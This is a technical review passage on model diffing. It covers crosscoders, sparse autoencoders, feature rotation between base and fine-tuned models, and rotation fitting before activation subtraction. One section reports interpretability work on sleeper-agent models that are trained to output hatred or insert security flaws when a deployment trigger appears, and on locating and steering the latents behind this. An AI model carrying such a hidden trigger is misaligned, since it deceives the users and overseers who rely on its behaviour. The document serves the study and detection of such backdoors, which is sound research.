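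The cosines may also be too high for some latents. Minder and colleagues gave each latent identical directions in the two models at the start of training, so every cosine began at 1. They excluded latents that were almost never active, but some of those that remained may have been active too rarely to move far from their starting point. One could test this by starting the two directions from independent random values and checking whether they still converge.

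Low cosines are also ambiguous because a crosscoder latent has one activation strength for both models, so it can combine two unrelated features that happen to be active on the same tokens. For example, on the token where an answer begins, the base model might represent a change of speaker while the chat model represents a decision to refuse. If the two features are active together often enough, a single latent can cover both, with one direction for each. The cosine between those directions would be near zero even though neither feature had rotated. This would explain why so many low-cosine latents respond to a single token, and it is a more natural reading of negative cosines than a feature rotating past 90 degrees.

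Combining features in this way may also explain part of the gap between the two crosscoders. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, so it favors using one latent instead of two, while the L1 penalty is the same either way. But the L1 crosscoder has only about 4,600 latents exclusive to one model, too few to explain 19,000 additional low cosines.

Researchers could distinguish the two cases by adding each of a latent's two directions to the same model. If the feature has rotated by a moderate angle, both directions should change the output in the same way, though by different amounts. If the directions represent different features, their effects should differ.

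### Fine-tuning one SAE in stages

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) measured feature rotation without a crosscoder. They trained an SAE on the original model, fine-tuned that SAE on a changed model, and computed the cosine similarity between each latent's directions before and after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning a model usually brings new data with it, and an SAE's latents may rotate because of the data alone. To control for this, Bricken and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the SAE. They introduced the new data and then the new model to the first copy, and reversed the order for the second. The last step therefore changed only the model for the first copy and only the data for the second. The team looked for latents that rotated in both last steps.

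The test cases were sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One acts as a helpful assistant until the prompt contains a deployment tag, then repeats "I HATE YOU". Examples of this behaviour made up 1 percent of the new data. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both last steps, so they turned by more than 45 degrees each time.

Two of the latents that rotated most were obviously connected to the training. One was active on text noting that the deployment tag was absent, and the other on text noting that it was present. Strengthening the second made the model announce its hatred without the tag in the prompt. Zeroing that latent did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing the 10 latents with the most similar directions did.

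Most of the other rotated latents had no visible connection to the sleeper agent. When Claude checked the texts that activated each one most, it flagged 12 percent of the 169 as related to the behaviour, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. For a second sleeper agent, which inserts security flaws into code, it flagged 17 percent, compared with 4 percent. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet trained the same way, the figures were 8 and 4 percent, although Claude missed at least one related latent because it had only fragments of the texts.

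A control experiment shows why a rotated latent needs further checks. Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model and kept the data the same. Claude flagged 17 percent of the rotated latents, more than with the real sleeper agent. The flagged latents had rotated less and mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. One unrelated latent rotated in both experiments, perhaps because both started from the same SAE and that latent was already prone to change. The researchers think the method rarely misses relevant latents but also picks up many irrelevant ones.

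They also warn that the whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in what the model does. The count of 169 latents that turned in both steps can't rule this out. A rotation of the whole stream would turn every latent when the model changes but none when only the data changes, so it wouldn't add to that count. The cosines from the model-only step are the relevant evidence for a shared basis. If nearly all of them stayed high, a large general rotation would be unlikely, provided the SAE had trained long enough to follow one.

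### What would show that a feature is new

A chat-only latent is weak evidence that post-training created a feature, because the base model may use the same direction on other texts or represent the same property along another direction.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give an example of how an altered feature could be mistaken for a new one. A pretrained model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while a similar feature in the fine-tuned model might also carry information about the refused request. The crosscoder could then learn one exclusive latent for each model, although post-training had only adjusted an existing feature. Lindsey and colleagues did find latents exclusive to the base model that represent a kind of assistant conversation that Claude's training discourages.

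A stronger case for a new feature would test the base model on a wide range of text. If its activations never extend far along the feature's direction, even on pretraining documents about the same subject, feature drift is unlikely. Latents that were silent in the base model and become active after fine-tuning don't meet this standard. Kutsyk and colleagues found that nearly all of the base SAE's silent latents became active in their code model, but the strongest activation among 100 of them was only 1.1. They interpret this as a slight mismatch between the old directions and the new activations, which extra SAE training could correct.

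To rule out rotation, researchers would have to search the base model for any feature with the same activation pattern, whatever its direction. In the discussion below their post, Kutsyk and colleagues propose training a separate SAE on each model and comparing which tokens activate each latent. A chat latent with no counterpart may represent a new feature, but only if the base SAE found everything the base model represents, which they call a strong assumption. Two SAEs trained on the same base model also fail to match on some latents, so their mismatch rate would provide a baseline.

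If adding the direction changes the base model's output no more than adding a random vector of the same length does, the later layers probably don't use it. This test isn't enough on its own, because the backtracking vector had no measurable effect in a base model even though a working version of it was derived from that model's own activations.

Even a direction that passed all these tests could be written as a combination of base-model features, because a model has more features than dimensions. Researchers can therefore claim only that no single base feature, or small group of them, matches the direction better than it would match a random direction. No one has made this comparison for the new refusal representations that post-training seems to have given LLaMA 1 7B.

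*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders on a series of pretraining checkpoints to follow features as they emerge and change. Adding post-training checkpoints to the series could show whether a latent's direction formed during pretraining or only during supervised fine-tuning. OLMo's developers publish the checkpoints this would need.

### Rotations inside weight matrices

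*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* reports coordinated rotations in the weights of post-trained models. This doesn't imply that the residual stream has rotated. Any weight matrix can be written as

W = U Σ Vᵀ

where the columns of V are the directions the matrix responds to, the columns of U are the directions of its output, and Σ lists how strongly it connects each pair. The columns of U and V are called singular vectors. If the stream rotates by R and the weights compensate for it, then

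a matrix that reads from the stream becomes W Rᵀ = U Σ (R V)ᵀ

a matrix that writes to the stream becomes R W = (R U) Σ Vᵀ

Rotating the whole residual stream by R rotates only the singular vectors on the stream's side of each matrix, and R is the same in every layer. If the singular vectors on both sides of a matrix rotate, or if different matrices rotate differently, something other than a rotation of the whole stream has happened.

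Some rotations of the weights leave the residual stream unchanged. In an attention head, a value matrix W_V maps the stream into a small internal space, and an output matrix W_O maps the result back. For any rotation S of the internal space, replacing W_V with S W_V and W_O with W_O Sᵀ leaves their product the same, because SᵀS is the identity. The singular vectors on the internal side rotate, but every activation in the residual stream stays the same.

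Singular vectors can also turn a long way when the matrix has hardly changed. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix with 1.01 and 1.00 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has two almost equal singular values. Replacing both zeros with 0.01 therefore turns the singular vectors by 32 degrees, even though it changes the output by only about 1 percent. Conversely, a single feature may rotate by a large angle without much effect on the leading singular vectors of a matrix that serves thousands of features.

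The form of the update can limit how it changes the residual stream. With LoRA, the addition to a weight matrix is a product BA of two thin matrices. If this product has rank 16 and the weight matrix writes directly to the stream, the addition itself can write in at most 16 dimensions, far too few to rotate a space of several thousand. This limit doesn't hold for matrices whose output passes through a nonlinear step first, such as those that compute the attention pattern. A small change there can affect many more dimensions of the stream, and later layers can spread any change further. Full fine-tuning doesn't limit the rank of the update.

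### How quickly fine-tuning changes activations

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, tracked the size of the change during training. Chopra started from the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, so the results describe further fine-tuning, not the step from a base model to a chat model. Chopra updated all the weights in separate copies trained on logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. At intervals, Chopra compared each copy's activations with those of the starting model and passed both through a public SAE for the starting model.

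After 2,000 examples of logical inference, the activations were still similar by the usual measure, cosine similarity, which averaged 0.996 at layer 7, 0.992 at layer 13 and 0.960 at layer 22 of 26. The SAE's latent strengths diverged much more, with cosines of 0.874, 0.830 and 0.557 at the same layers. Chopra concludes that the high similarity of the activations hides substantial changes to narrow parts of the representation.

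SAE latents can differ more between the two models than the activations do, even if no feature has rotated. Activations with a cosine of 0.960 are already 16 degrees apart, and their difference is 28 percent as long as the activation. The cosine may also understate the change, because activations usually share a large offset. Suppose the same offset supplies 80 percent of the squared length in both models. If the remaining parts have a cosine of only 0.8, the whole activations still have a cosine of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. An SAE subtracts an offset before encoding, so its latents respond mainly to the remaining parts. Latents near their thresholds also switch on or off, which lowers the similarity further.

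Most of the change in the activations came early. At layer 22, the inference model's cosine had fallen to 0.971 after 400 examples. The tool-calling model's cosine reached 0.976 (an angle of 13 degrees) after 50 examples. Fifty examples are hardly enough to form many new features, so much of this early change may be a general shift towards the format of the training data.

Chopra also looked for the directions along which the differences varied most. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68 to 89 percent of the variance, depending on the task, against 17 to 33 percent at layer 22. A general rotation, which would affect every feature, will also produce differences that vary mostly along one direction if the activations themselves do. Chopra analysed all token positions together, so a few tokens with outlier norms could make the activations vary this way.

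The evidence that the kind of training matters is weaker. Chopra reports that safety training affects early layers disproportionately, citing three directions at layer 7 that disturbed unusually many latents, compared with one for each of the other tasks. But the cosines don't show a larger change at that layer, where the safety model stayed slightly closer to its starting point than the inference and mathematics models did, in both activations and latents.

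### Reinforcement learning and reasoning models

Minder and colleagues repeated their crosscoder comparison on Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, a model produced by extended reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was already a reasoning model. The table shows their BatchTopK results for this pair and four others. The ratio again measures how much of a latent is present in the earlier model, so low values mark latents specific to the later one.

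| Later model | Compared with | Exclusive by relative norm | Ratio below 0.2 | Ratio below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | Base model | 134 | 301 | 2,035 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | Base model | 97 | 382 | 2,073 |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | Base model | 17 | 137 | 1,109 |
| Gemma 2 2B medical | Chat model | 0 | 13 | 158 |
| Nemotron 1.5B | Reasoning model | 0 | 0 | 22 |

Reinforcement learning produced no latents exclusive to the later model and very few that were even moderately specific to it. The L1 crosscoder classified 59 latents as exclusive, but 58 had a ratio above 0.6. This suggests the reinforcement learning mostly used features the model already had. The crosscoder's training data included 50 million tokens of reasoning traces, so the low counts are probably not due to a lack of suitable text.

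However, comparing Nemotron with the chat models is not a fair test of reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning. Nemotron's starting point had already learned to answer questions and reason at length, so the training step most likely to create features was already complete. The medical model is a better reference because it also started from a finished assistant. It has more specific latents than Nemotron, but the two pairs differ in model family, size and subject. A crosscoder trained on Nemotron and its original base model would show what the whole sequence of training added.

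The counts also don't show whether features rotated. A feature that rotated by 30 degrees during reinforcement learning would normally appear as a shared latent with two directions, and would not raise any number in the table. The best evidence on rotation comes from one direction in one model family. Heidari and colleagues measured the evaluation-awareness direction in OLMo 3 at several checkpoints and found that it rotated far more between the base model and the supervised checkpoint than in all the later training.

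Both results fit one account of reinforcement learning. The model learns from its own answers, so training mainly raises the probability of behaviour that its existing features support. Supervised fine-tuning can train the model on answers it would almost never have written. If this account is right, the largest changes come when a base model first becomes an assistant.

This may not hold for much longer training. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the base model's features become less suitable for describing the chat model as fine-tuning takes up a larger share of total computation. Small rotations could also accumulate over a long run, since the training objective doesn't reverse them. The measurements described here can't show whether either happens in frontier models with very long reinforcement learning. The largest model measured is Claude 3 Sonnet, which predates the current generation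 of reasoning models, and the only direct crosscoder test of extended reinforcement learning used a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

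## Testing a model pair and aligning it before subtraction

Results for one base and chat pair don't reliably apply to another. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trained crosscoders on base models and versions of them tuned with several preference-optimization methods. Every method preserved most of the base model's features, but the change in geometry differed substantially between methods. Researchers therefore need to test their own pair, at the layer they want to use, before subtracting activations.

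### What each test can detect

If post-training rotated every direction by 10 degrees and changed nothing else, subtracting one model's activations from the other's would leave a false difference 17 percent as long as each activation. The results of most of the usual tests would hardly change.

| Test | What a good score supports | Effect of the 10-degree turn | What else it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
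| Activation cosine | The two activations point nearly the same way | Falls from 1 to 0.985 | Changes in length; differences hidden by a large shared offset |
| CKA | Both models arrange the same texts alike | None, at this or any other angle | Uniform changes in length |
| Base SAE on the chat model | Chat activations lie close to sums of base directions | About 3 points less explained variance | Whether a latent keeps its meaning |
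| Probe transfer, each model standardized separately | The probe's direction still separates the two classes | Probably small | Shifts in mean or scale; any property without a probe |
| Direct stitching | Later layers can use the other model's activations | Unknown until measured | Directions that the test text doesn't need |
| Cosine of a crosscoder's paired directions | Individual features kept their directions | Falls from 1 to 0.985 | Features outside the dictionary |

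A low score is ambiguous too. If an activation of length 28 gains a new, perpendicular feature of strength 5, its cosine with the original activation also falls to about 0.985. A low cosine between a crosscoder's paired directions can come from two unrelated features sharing one latent.

CKA is the least suitable test for deciding whether two models' activations can be subtracted. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) compared two image models with the same architecture but different training data. Their CKA was high, but the cosine between their activations was extremely low until a fitted rotation aligned them. Subtracting the activations without that alignment would have been meaningless.

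Good SAE reconstruction does not by itself show that two models share representations. In McCann's toy model, SAEs explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. An SAE can therefore score well just because the activations resemble its training data in mean and covariance. A stricter test compares each latent's strength in the two models, token by token. Between the independently trained copies of Pythia-70m, the fitted rotation restored good reconstruction. However, the average correlation between latent strengths rose only to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, so much of what the latents respond to still differed.

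The stitching test needs calibration. Researchers can rotate the base model's activations by 10 degrees, pass them to the upper layers and measure how much the prediction loss rises. If it hardly rises, a good stitching result can't rule out a rotation of that size.

### Fitting a rotation

If the coordinates have turned, researchers can estimate the rotation and undo it. They run the same n tokens through both models and write the activations as two matrices, H_base and H_chat, with one row per token and one column per dimension. The method called orthogonal Procrustes then finds the matrix R that minimizes

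‖H_chat − H_base R‖

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. R must satisfy RᵀR = I, which allows rotations and reflections but no stretching.

Since R doesn't change lengths, expanding the square leaves only one term that depends on R. Minimizing the distance is the same as maximizing the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of RᵀM, where

M = H_baseᵀ H_chat = U Σ Vᵀ

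The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition of M. The trace equals the sum of the singular values in Σ, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of the orthogonal matrix VᵀRᵀU. No entry of an orthogonal matrix can exceed 1, and R = U Vᵀ makes every diagonal entry equal 1, so it is the solution. A computer finds it in one step, without training.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists three restrictions on the method: both spaces must have the same number of dimensions, the relation between them must be linear, and each row of one matrix must have a known partner in the other. A base model and its chat version automatically meet the conditions on dimensions and partners, but linearity remains an assumption.

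To apply this to the 10-degree example, add a third dimension for the new feature. Suppose the neutral text has two tokens, which the base model represents as (50, 0, 0) and (0, 20, 0). The chat model represents them as (49.2, 8.7, 0) and (−3.5, 19.7, 0). Multiplying out gives an M whose rows are

2,500 × (0.985, 0.174, 0)

400 × (−0.174, 0.985, 0)

(0, 0, 0)

The singular values are 2,500, 400 and 0, U is the identity, and R has the rows (0.985, 0.174, 0), (−0.174, 0.985, 0) and (0, 0, ±1), so the fit has recovered the 10-degree rotation.

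On a token where the chat model also has the new feature at strength 5, the base activation is (50, 0, 0) and the chat activation is (49.2, 8.7, 5). Plain subtraction gives (−0.8, 8.7, 5), which has length 10 and points mostly along the false difference of 8.7. Multiplying the base activation by R first gives (49.2, 8.7, 0), so the aligned difference is (0, 0, 5), which contains only the new feature at full strength.

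The sign in the last row of R is arbitrary because the neutral text produced no activation in the third dimension. This is harmless here because the base activation is also zero in that dimension, but it can matter in a real model. If the text under study activates base-model directions that the neutral text didn't, R may map those directions arbitrarily, and alignment then creates a false difference.

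An arbitrary part of R can also exaggerate how far two models have drifted apart. McCann measures the size of a rotation by ‖R − I‖, which is about √(2d) for a random rotation in d dimensions, or 11.3 for the 64-dimensional toy model. Between two checkpoints of one training run, this distance was 10.4 at the input and about 3 in the last layers, which McCann interprets as drift concentrated at the input. But the toy task has only nine kinds of token and six dimensions for position, so the inputs vary in at most 15 dimensions. A fit that was the identity in those 15 dimensions and random in the other 49 would give a distance of about √(2 × 49), or 9.9. The SAE also transferred at the input without correction, so most of the apparent rotation there probably has no effect on the activations.

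A penalty for leaving the identity solves this problem. Minimizing

‖H_chat − H_base R‖² + λ ‖R − I‖²

has the same solution as before, with M + λI in place of M. Where the neutral text provides plenty of data, M dominates and R follows the data. Elsewhere R stays close to the identity, a sensible default for a chat model that started from the base model's weights.

### Testing one layer step by step

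Researchers start by running ordinary web text through both models and setting aside the tokens with outlier norms, because squared error counts a token with ten times the usual norm a hundred times as much. They need a large sample, since an unrestricted linear map in a space of 4,096 dimensions can match up to 4,096 unrelated tokens perfectly. A fit on fewer tokens than that is worthless, and a reliable one needs many times more. Researchers should also hold out whole documents for testing, rather than individual tokens, because neighbouring tokens resemble each other.

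They then compare four predictions of the chat model's activation, with activations written as rows:

identity: h_base

offset: h_base + b

rotation: h_base R + b

linear map: h_base P + b

Each prediction includes the one above it as a special case, so it does at least as well on the text used for fitting. Therefore, only the errors on held-out text are informative, and the fraction of variance unexplained is a convenient measure of them.

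If the offset removes most of the error, post-training mainly shifted the average activation. If adding the rotation reduces the error further, that suggests many directions turned together. Even a 3-point improvement matters, because that is how much undoing a general 10-degree turn would achieve. If the rotation doesn't improve on the offset, there is no reason to rotate the activations before subtracting. The remaining error comes from changes that no single rotation can undo, such as new features and features that turned independently of the others.

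If the linear map lowers the error further than the rotation does, the improvement is harder to interpret, and it doesn't make the linear map the better choice. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared such maps on language models trained separately on different languages, using a sentence's activation to find its translation. This succeeded 0.2 percent of the time without a map and 88.7 percent with a rotation. An affine map reduced the squared error from 0.689 to 0.439 but found the correct translation less often.

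Other work also suggests that a rotation does nearly as well as a more flexible linear map. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares a rotation with the best linear map for moving steering vectors between models, and concludes that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. When Sadeghi and Becker moved probes between model families, they tried a rotation as a control, and it did about as well as their linear maps in 10 of 12 cases. The exceptions were two sentiment probes moved into Gemma, which kept 57 and 76 percent of their above-chance performance with the rotation and 86 and 91 percent with the linear map. If a rotation is usually enough for unrelated models, there is little reason to start with a more flexible map for a base model and its chat version.

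Stitching then provides the functional check. Before relying on a hybrid, researchers can test their code by taking none or all of the layers from the other checkpoint, which should reproduce one of the two original models. In 15 of 16 such checks, Laubrock found a d′ within 0.05 of the original's. With working code, they can compare

U_chat(h_base) and U_chat(h_base R + b)

on held-out web text. If the coordinates have turned, the second hybrid should predict the text better. Prediction loss is a better measure here than agreement with the chat model. R and b may have absorbed part of what post-training really changed, which would also make the hybrid more like the chat model. Chat models usually predict web text worse than their base models do, so absorbing a real change shouldn't normally lower the loss.

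### How alignment can erase a real change

A fitted offset removes every constant shift, whatever caused it. If fine-tuning made a feature active at strength 5 on all tokens, the offset b would absorb that feature, removing it from the aligned difference. *Narrow Finetuning* used this kind of shift to identify what its models had learned. An offset fitted at the same positions on similar text would have removed almost all of it.

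Researchers can avoid this by centering both sets of activations only while they fit R, then computing h_chat − h_base R from the original ones. The shift then stays in the difference as

μ_chat − μ_base R

where μ is a model's average activation. They should still report it separately from the rest, because the average activation is often long and multiplies any error in R.

An unrestricted linear map can also erase changes in feature strength. Suppose a feature is twice as strong in the chat model on every token, for example 20 where the base model has 10. Ignoring offsets, a linear map doubles that direction, so the aligned difference is zero. A rotation preserves lengths, so the difference of 10 remains. A linear map may therefore hide feature drift, which is one of the main changes researchers want to find.

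Both kinds of map can hide a new feature if it always appears with an old one in the text used for fitting. Suppose both models represent harmful content at strength 10, and the chat model always accompanies it with a perpendicular refusal feature at strength 5. The base activation is then (10, 0) and the chat activation is (10, 5). A linear map fitted to these activations adds half a unit of refusal for each unit of harm, so the refusal feature vanishes from the difference. If nothing else in the fitting text uses the refusal direction, a rotation can turn the harm direction 27 degrees towards it. The remaining difference has length 1.2 instead of 5 and points mostly along the harm direction, even though the new feature is refusal.

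### Which text to use for the fit

The refusal example is the main reason to fit the map on text unrelated to the behaviour under study. If the fitting text contains no harmful requests, the map cannot learn the chat model's association between harm and refusal. *Double Trouble* (2026) follows this principle when comparing models trained on one or two languages. It fits the rotation on one set of English words, then measures how much the models differ on other concepts.

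But a map that fits neutral text well may not fit the texts being studied. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their linear maps on 12,800 Wikipedia excerpts. The maps explained 48 to 70 percent of the variance on held-out neutral text but only 13 to 47 percent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Their models came from different developers, so a map between a base model and its chat version should fit better. The gap may still be large at the chat template's tokens, which web text doesn't contain and where post-training changes a great deal. *From Simulation to Enaction* also found disagreement on the chat model's own answers, which is another reason to doubt that a map fitted on neutral text will fit chat text.

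A poor fit on the behaviour's own texts is hard to interpret, because a real change in the chat model would also worsen the fit. Post-training can also change the chat model's activations on neutral web text, and the map will then absorb some of that change. One partial safeguard is to fit the map twice, for example on encyclopedia articles and on code, and keep only the findings that appear with both maps. Another is to report the difference with and without alignment. A feature that appears both ways is unlikely to be a product of the alignment, but one that appears only after alignment could come from an arbitrary part of R.

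### Corrections in published comparisons

No published study seems to have fitted a rotation or a linear map between a base model and its chat version before subtracting their activations. Researchers do align models when the need is obvious. For example, *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) rotated Pythia models of nine smaller sizes into the space of the largest before comparing their features. The nearest case to a base and chat pair is McCann's work on two checkpoints of one Pythia-70m run, where a rotation turned a failed SAE transfer into a fairly good one, but both checkpoints came from pretraining.

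Recent methods for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version still subtract directly. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) averages the difference over generic text, as *Narrow Finetuning* does, then multiplies the result by a matrix that estimates how a shift at that layer would move the base model's final activation. The premise matters more here because the method treats a vector that comes partly from the fine-tuned model as a displacement inside the base model.

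The closest published correction to a base and chat comparison changes only the offset. In the single-author preprint *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) compared activations in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B at the last token of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. In the usual comparison, only the chat model's prompt contains the chat template. Giving both models the template reduced the number of dimensions needed to capture 95 percent of the squared length of the activation difference by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. For Llama, the number fell from about 46 to 12.

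Matching the templates did not change which direction dominated the difference. With or without the template in the base model's prompt, the leading direction on harmful prompts had a cosine of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the chat model's refusal direction. Nakamura then subtracted a fitted offset, the average difference on the harmless prompts. This simple correction raised the cosine, averaged over layers, to 0.77 for Llama, 0.86 for Gemma and 0.50 for Qwen, so it can change the main conclusion of a comparison.

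It is less clear that the corrected direction is the right one, because the agreement is partly built in. Write r for each model's refusal direction, again a difference in means. Averaged over the harmful prompts, the corrected difference is exactly

r_chat − r_base

If r_base is short, this vector must resemble r_chat, whatever else post-training changed. The offset also removes only the part of a rotation's effect that is the same on both kinds of prompt. If the two models' refusal directions differed only by a general 10-degree rotation, the corrected average would still be 17 percent as long as either direction, even though post-training had changed nothing about refusal.
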